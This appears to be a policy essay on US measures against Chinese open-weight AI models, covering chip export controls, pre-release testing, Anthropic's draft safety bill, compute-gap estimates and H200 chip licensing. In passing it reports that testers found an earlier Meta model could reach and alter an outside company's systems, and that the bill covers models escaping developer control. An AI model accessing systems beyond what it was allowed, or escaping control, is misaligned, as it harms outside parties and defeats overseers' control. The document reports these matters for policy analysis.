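| Limits on hosting | Hinder criminals who lack hardware | Protect customers of American clouds |
| Chip controls | Restrict very large operations in China and slow the next model | Slow the next model |
| Mandatory testing | Too late for this model, but could stop the next one | Too late for this model, and useful for the next only if tests find the fault |

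Chip controls do so little about the criminals because a single attack takes very little compute. AISI tested models on a simulated break-in with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt that used the full limit cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 cost roughly three times as much per task as GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, which would put a K3 attempt at around $135 and a thousand attempts at $135,000. No export control could keep that much compute from a criminal group.

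A state intelligence service running thousands of copies of a model day and night would need whole data centres, and chip controls have some effect at that scale. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the US rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China and certain other countries. This might expose a very large operation on rented American chips. It wouldn't help much against a small gang elsewhere, or against an army that already owns its hardware.

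The example is unfair to chip controls in one respect, because Amodei proposed them mainly to prevent a future military lead and claimed only that they would help indirectly with misuse. But it shows that controls and bans fail in different cases. A ban on use would have the most effect in the last column, where chip controls do nothing about the model already in circulation. Neither does much to stop criminals who already have the weights.

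Some critics think open weights weaken chip controls even for their main purpose. An August article in Just Security accepted that controls on sensitive equipment impose real costs and delays, but argued that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI, because people worldwide now improve and adapt open models. This is plausible for models already released. It is less plausible for the secret military model that Amodei feared most, because its developer would still have to train it, and outsiders could not help improve a model they had no access to.

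### Whether open weights favour attackers or defenders

If nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is released, the outcome depends on whether defenders can fix their systems before attackers use the model. The July industry letter said that open weights help defenders, but Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Stout argued that a frontier subscription at $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices, while a free model that runs locally could help defenders check messages for fraud, review security logs and sort through warnings. According to Stout, this was part of the reason DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. Lawfare's July article opposed an outright ban. It said American companies' reasons for choosing Chinese open-weight models include proven ability at cybersecurity tasks, lower cost and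 the freedom to run them on their own machines.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best measurements of how much time defenders have. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work a technically minded novice could do to work for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

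AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. The researchers gave less weight to the longer attacks because they had fewer of them. They also declined to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. K3 had not repeated it by July, judging by its poor results on the browser attacks that AISI and CAISI set.

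A few months may be enough to patch software, at least for an organisation that installs its updates, but not to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, which was Amodei's point about biology. AISI's finding doesn't settle that part of the dispute, because the institute measured only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The evidence on biology is thinner. MacCarthy recounts how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone but leaves open whether the instructions would have worked.

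So the balance probably differs between fields. There is a fair case that open weights help defenders in computer security, because those defenders are numerous, can use the same models and can fix faults quickly. Defenders in biology cannot respond nearly as fast, so Amodei's caution is better supported there.

### Mandatory testing

Amodei wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The industry proposals he praised would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. He thought the idea was "close to a consensus".

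It was further from a consensus on open-weight models than he suggested. MacCarthy wrote in August that the Trump administration's new review programme was formally voluntary and apparently left out open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. He thought this made little sense. Meta, for instance, planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although testers had found that an earlier closed version could reach and alter an outside company's systems. Chinese models also seem to need review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported on an evaluation that placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety.

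MacCarthy rejects the usual objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards afterwards. People can also remove safety features from closed models by distillation or further training, MacCarthy argues, and nobody takes this as a reason to leave those features out. This is a fair reason to test, but it doesn't settle what to test. Criminals will use the version without safeguards, so a useful test would have to examine that version too. A very capable model might then fail even if its developer had carefully trained it to refuse harmful requests. Amodei hoped that research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" might make open-weight models safer.

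He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective. Open weights are a large part of the reason. An American regulator can keep an untested closed model off the American market fairly well, but if China allows a developer to publish untested weights, people in every country can download them, including countries that require tests. A treaty that left out one major developer's country would therefore leave a gap in every country's testing.

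Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance development and security, which its regulation of generative AI emphasizes equally. Webster noted that President Xi Jinping had called for openness in a speech on 17 July and, in the next of his four points, for "security and controllability". MacCarthy proposed that the United States make safety tests a condition of access to its market, which would give China a reason to cooperate, and argued that exempting open models gave up this leverage.

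### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June. The bill was much weaker than a reader of Amodei's July post might have expected.

The bill would have required frontier developers to undergo periodic assessments by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill would have had to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

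The government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gave much the same thresholds. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

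*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act at addressing companies' security and AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research.

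The lack of standards is hard to reconcile with the framework that the bill was supposed to put into law. In June, Amodei asked governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they had enough funding and access.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws and to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses that power. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejected most of it. He wanted the government to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about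 it in court later. Cimino had compared the draft's procedure with the handling of urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that even in those cases the government can get a temporary court order without notice, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for wanting a court involved, after the government had forced it to switch off two models in June. The delay may be tolerable for a closed model, since a judge who takes a week to rule leaves the public at risk for that week but can then end the risk. For an open-weight model, the order has to come before the release. Amodei had asked in July for tests before release, but under the draft, evaluators would have assessed models periodically, and a developer could publish a model's weights between two assessments. A court could still order American companies to stop hosting the model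 after that, but it could not get the weights back.

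## Does compute limit how good Chinese models can be?

Amodei prefers chip controls to a ban because he thinks the controls limit how good the next Chinese model can be. Whether he is right depends on how closely a model's ability follows the compute used to train it, and on how much less compute Chinese developers have. Most published estimates of the compute gap imply that Chinese models should trail American ones by about eight to eighteen months, depending on which chips one counts. In 2026, testers mostly measured gaps of three to eight months. Much of the argument over chip controls is about why the measured gap is smaller.

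### What scaling laws predict

Researchers call a language model's average error in predicting text its loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Amodei and other researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell as a power of the compute they used:

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results, and α is about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, whatever the starting point. That is why developers keep building larger data centres for gains that look modest. Later versions of the law add a minimum loss that more compute cannot reduce, because text is partly unpredictable.

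The law assumes that the developer enlarges the model and its training data as compute grows. It doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain, or how useful an 11 percent lower loss would be to an army or a software company. Amodei's figures of 20, 40 and 60 percent of coding tasks were his own illustration of the idea.

The law also describes a single training method. A better method reaches the same loss with less compute. Developers now put much of their effort into a later stage of training that the 2020 law does not cover, in which they reward a model for solving problems. So scaling laws are good evidence that a developer with more compute will get a better model if everyone uses the same methods, but they don't show that a developer with less compute can never catch up.

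### How much less compute China has

Anthropic's figures for Huawei's computing power, 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, come from *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by McGuire that the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the number of chips each company was likely to make. TPP, the measure used in US export rules, combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. He assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026 and just over 10 million in 2027.

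McGuire used two sets of assumptions for Huawei, and Anthropic quoted the result that was more favorable to Huawei. In that case, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. In the other, Huawei makes half as many chips, which was still at the high end of public estimates, and its share falls to 1 percent by 2027. The share falls even though Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's when McGuire wrote, and the two companies' roadmaps implied that it would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

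Epoch AI reached almost the same figure for 2026 by a different method, starting from the supply of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Chinese manufacturers make very little of it. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia would produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore have just under 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

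Only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million Huawei chips would use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million would use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest would use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out during 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei's other problem is lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier TSMC. Epoch AI expects that difference to last until 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by wiring thousands of weaker chips together, but its software is far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could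 not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems "is a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware. But a developer can adapt a finished model to run on Huawei chips without having trained it on them, so this optimisation is weak evidence that the models were trained on domestic chips. Nvidia also benefits if Washington believes that the controls are pointless, because it wants to sell to China.

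#### Counting the chips Chinese developers can use

Comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia measure what China could make for itself. They overstate the gap in what Chinese developers actually have, since those developers also use foreign chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate, tries to count all of them. It arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

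- rented abroad: about 1,026,000
- made in China: about 904,000
- bought legally from foreign companies: about 460,000
- smuggled: about 452,000

By this count, Chinese-made chips supplied less than a third of China's compute. China's total was about an eighth or a seventh of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If Americans could use all the rest, they had about six times as much as China.

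The rented and smuggled amounts come from simulations built on scattered reports, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that they are rough. The site also published a second estimate, which adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do and calculates how many chips it requires. This also came to 2.8 million, and the two writers did not compare results until they had finished. But the agreement depends on an assumption in the second estimate, as ChinaTalk explains, that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

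Other counts differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at that date and China had 4.6 million, a threefold difference before adjusting for chip quality. The Institute for Progress (IFP) looked only at new production, and estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled to China.

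Anthropic's figure of 11 lies between these, but it is for a scenario with tighter restrictions than the United States had adopted when Anthropic wrote in May 2026.

Chinese companies say they are short of chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cites similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. Anthropic quoted an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". These companies would like to buy American chips, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. But Moonshot also turned away new subscribers after it launched K3, which a company with spare chips would be unlikely to do.

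The controls may not be the only cause of the compute shortage. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially startups, were short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips to fill their data centres. That may be true of Alibaba, but it is less convincing for a startup, which would struggle to pay for a frontier-sized cluster even if Nvidia were free to sell it one.

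### From a compute gap to a lag in months

A simple model turns a ratio of compute into a delay. Suppose the leading developer has k times as much training compute as the follower, both increase their compute g-fold each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result e-fold each year. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of g × e a year, and it reaches the leader's present level once that growth has made up the factor k. The lag in years is therefore:

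T = ln(k) ÷ ln(g × e)

With k = 11, g = 4 and e = 3, this gives 2.40 ÷ 2.48, or about 0.97 years. With no growth in compute (g = 1) and e = 4, the result would be 21 months.

McGuire gives 4.2 for g, the average yearly growth in the compute of frontier training runs since 2018. The value of e is less certain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes e about 2.8. Amodei guessed about 4. The table uses both values to give a range.

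| What the estimate counts | Source | US advantage (k) | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips at the end of 2025, whatever their quality | CSIS | 3 | about 5 months |
| All compute Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented chips | ChinaTalk | 6 | 8 to 9 months |
| Compute if the US tightens its restrictions | Anthropic | 11 | 10 to 12 months |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | McGuire, Epoch AI | 25 | 14 to 16 months |
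| All compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | IFP | 21 to 49 | 13 to 19 months |

The lag depends on the logarithm of k, so each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 therefore looks hard to achieve. Tight controls might produce the roughly 12- to 17-fold advantage needed for a 12-month lead, but a 24-month lead requires a 140- to 280-fold advantage, which is more than any of these estimates.

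IFP estimated that unrestricted sales of H200 chips would shrink the American advantage in compute made in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The predicted lag for Chinese models would then be about nine months if the advantage were 6.7 times, and less than one month if it were 1.2 times.

The model makes some strong assumptions: that both sides put the same share of their compute into training frontier models, that good methods spread freely and at once, and that the ratio k stays the same. If McGuire is right that Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's will halve between 2026 and 2027, a China that relied on Huawei would fall about three months further behind.

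The assumption of equal shares is the most problematic, because a country with less compute can still concentrate it. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that all Chinese developers together keep the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s for training, less than a twentieth of the country's compute. When McGuire wrote, the largest data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have roughly the same processing power as H100s. A tenth of China's compute, gathered in one place, would have matched Colossus.

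Pooling China's compute to train one model would be hard. The chips differ in type and belong to competing companies, and more than a third of the compute is abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the foreign share for large training runs, though Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do so already. Still, the government could order companies to pool their chips for one very strong model and accept that other work would suffer. The national total is therefore a tighter limit on how many frontier models China can train, and how many people can use them, than on how good its best model can be. This matters for Amodei's argument because he most fears a single secret model.

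### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines results from many tests. Its figures predate Kimi K3. The average is close to the eight or nine months that the simple model predicts for the compute Chinese developers can actually access.

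The more recent measurements of the lag behind American models range from CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek in April to Raschka's three for K3 and K3.1 Pro. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that American models improve more in a month than they used to. A shorter lag can therefore mean as large a difference in ability as a longer lag once did.

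Others thought K3 had nearly closed the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarised his view that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. But Moonshot itself admitted that K3 trailed the best American models overall. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that, on the 35 tests for which Moonshot had published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

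Some reports express the gap as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record. These percentages compare scores, so it is hard to tell from them how far behind Chinese models are in time. The last few points on a difficult test may take a year to gain, or a single new model may gain them all at once.

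An average lag also hides large differences between skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3, though strong at web-page code, answered only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. K3 was also weak at hacking, although it scored 32 percent on the browser attacks set by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

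All of these measurements use models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Chinese developers may hold models back too. But Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching it, so the measured gap is probably somewhat smaller than the real one.

### Efficiency, leaked chips or copied answers

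The United States has restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022, and four years later Chinese developers were still only months behind. Some critics, including those in Just Security, take this as a sign that compute matters less than Amodei claims. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued instead that Chinese and American models can be similar even when the United States has a large lead in compute. RAND thought the lead would matter most for how widely a country could use AI across its economy, and warned policymakers not to judge the lead by test scores. It also expected China to match American models in 2025, which did not happen.

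The best-developed version of the objection is about efficiency. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, interviewed Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, about the "attention" mechanism in language models. Attention compares each piece of text with all the others to find the connections that matter, so the computation required rises steeply with the length of the text. Burke said Chinese developers had found ways to cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. They looked for these methods because they were short of compute, while American developers at first used more chips.

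A tenfold saving on attention reduces total compute much less than a tenfold saving on the whole model. If attention made up half of the total, the saving would cut compute by 45 percent, and an elevenfold American advantage would shrink to about sixfold. The predicted lag would fall by two or three months, but only until American developers adopted the same method, which is easy to study when Chinese developers publish their models.

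Anthropic replies that finding better methods itself takes compute. This is plausible in the long run, but it fits badly with the history of attention, where, according to Burke, the side with less compute was first to find ways to save it. A shortage of compute seems to change what researchers look for, as well as how many experiments they can run.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have kept up mainly because they obtain American chips despite the controls and train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless".

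Leaked chips alone probably can't explain a three-month lag. ChinaTalk's estimate already includes smuggled and rented chips, and it still implies a lag of eight or nine months. The predicted lag falls to about five months only near the top of the estimate's range, at 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Something else must account for the rest, whether distillation, methods Americans have not adopted, heavy concentration on a few models, or American companies holding back their best work.

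Knowing how much compute a particular Chinese model used would help to separate these explanations. Suppose Moonshot matched an American model three months after its release. If both companies had equally good methods, Moonshot would have needed about three quarters of the American company's compute, since three months of shared progress would have saved the rest. If an audit or a leak showed that Moonshot had used roughly that much, access to chips would be the explanation, and stricter enforcement should slow the next model. If Moonshot had used only a tenth of the American company's compute, efficient methods or distillation would explain most of its model's performance.

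Telling those two apart requires different evidence. Outsiders can rebuild the published methods in small models, train them without any American outputs and measure how much compute the methods save. They can also look at skills that are hard to copy by training on another model's answers. K3's weakness at hacking hints at distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised as a possible reason. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a competitor would have fewer good answers to train on. According to thezvi, K3 was also further behind in its basic training on text than in the later stages, where another model's answers help most. But a model from a small company that put its limited compute into popular skills such as web design would show much the same pattern.

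Stricter enforcement would be another test of whether compute limits Chinese models. If the United States stopped all the smuggling and renting that ChinaTalk counted, its compute advantage would roughly double, from about 6 times to about 13, and the predicted lag would grow by three or four months. The rule of 16 November 2026 on overseas data centres is a partial step towards this. Developers have already trained the models they will release over the next few months, so any effect probably won't show until well into 2027. Even then, an increase in the lag from three months to four or five would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases.

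## Licensed chip sales to China and the growth of Chinese chipmaking

In Anthropic's July post, Amodei wrote that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". The government was already licensing such sales. Since January 2026 it had been willing to approve exports of Nvidia's H200, and by the end of May it had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. Amodei was therefore criticising the existing policy on chips as well as a possible ban on models. He did not directly answer the main argument for licensing chip sales, which is that China will depend on American chips as long as it can buy them, and will build its own if it can't.

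### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The controls, which the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, required a licence for chips above a certain speed and for the tools to make them. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under the limits. Its A800 and H800 kept most of the speed of its best chips but transferred data between chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS based the limits on TPP instead, and Nvidia produced the H20, which had less than a sixth of the TPP of its H100. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers had been buying abroad.

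The Trump administration at first tightened the controls further by stopping sales of the H20 in April 2025. It allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. According to the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200, and its rival AMD the MI325X, if they paid the government a 25 percent fee.

This was a much larger concession. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. It was a standard product that American companies were still using, one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chips. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) described it as the most advanced AI chip that Chinese customers could legally buy.

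### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the announcement into effect on 15 January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X falls just under both limits, and the H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, meets them easily. Blackwell chips are well above the TPP limit.

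To qualify for the easier review, an exporter had to certify several things:

- **Supply:** The sale would not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- **Volume:** Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Buyer:** The Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. The sale also had to comply with the existing rules on military use.
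- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory would confirm the chips' performance before export, though it could test a sample from each batch.

Only the conditions on the buyer concern what happens to the chips in China, and they rely heavily on the buyer's own screening. The laboratory checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter has stated. The supply and volume conditions mostly protect American customers.

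The volume cap also seems fairly loose, because it is based on all the units of a chip that US customers have received, and the H200 was already more than two years old. If those customers had received two million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could have bought one million.

The easier review applied only to exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, pay a 25 percent tariff on them and send them out again. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxed the import instead.

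BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Alibaba could therefore hope for a licence to put H200s in a data centre in Shanghai, but should have expected a refusal for a data centre in Malaysia. American officials can presumably monitor a site in Malaysia more easily, so it is hard to see this distinction as a security measure.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". At a House hearing that week, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned against giving China wider access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

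### Approvals, deliveries and the halt

The scale of the licensing became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the government's records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

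Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dated the approvals to the period from December 2025 through May 2026. The committee had highlighted four of the buyers:

- Tencent: 150,000 chips
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD, a carmaker: 4,000

Together these four account for less than a third of the total. Reuters had reported in May that the government had approved ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

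All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military. Licensing sales to them looks inconsistent with the rule's condition about military use, but the list does not itself forbid exports. Inquisitr noted that the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences.

The quantity is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument than the names. If every approved chip matched the H200, the approvals would equal all the output Epoch AI expected from Huawei in 2026. Adding them to the compute ChinaTalk counted would cut the American advantage from about six times to between four and five. Under the previous section's simple model, this would shorten the Chinese models' lag by one or two months. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million, the lag would have shrunk by three to five months.

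#### Beijing's limits on imports

Most of the chips did not get that far. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), a short Bloomberg notice from the day BIS posted the rule, also carried a headline about David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy.

Beijing let in the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, fewer than the committee's later figure for Tencent. Most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, James added. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, companies had to leave them in Hong Kong, which lacked the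 electricity to run them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, described China as rationing the chips instead of banning them. In July officials had reportedly told companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training models. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

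| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters asked to sell | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| BIS approved by the end of May | 879,868 | Inquisitr |
| In storage in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Beijing might let in, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| Several large internet companies had received | about 10,000 each | AsiaOne |

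Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

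The $2.4 billion in revenue looks too small to cover the stockpile of 600,000 H200s. That would be $4,000 per chip, while the server prices imply around $37,000 per chip even before the increase. Nvidia must either have sold most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters or not have sold it yet.

Several causes could explain the halt. Beijing was still holding back chips Nvidia had already sent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that new export rules had come out the previous day and that Nvidia had just set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major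 changes in our marketplace".

The January rule was still in force in early December, so Nvidia could presumably resume sales if it and Beijing both wanted to.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress began trying to take back some control over chip exports before BIS published its rule. In December 2025, soon after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the Commerce Department to license exports, re-exports and transfers of certain chips (Roll Call, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would then have 30 days to review a licence and could try to block it (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026).

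Mast compared this with the way Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976. The House Foreign Affairs Committee argued when it announced the bill that technologies that shift military power need congressional oversight. But such a power may be weak, because Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. A review would still force the government to tell Congress about each sale before the chips left, whereas the public learned the 2026 totals six months late.

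Sacks opposed the bill. He endorsed a post on X that said the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China, ArcaMax reported. The House committee nevertheless approved it on 21 January by 42 votes to 2. By then the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

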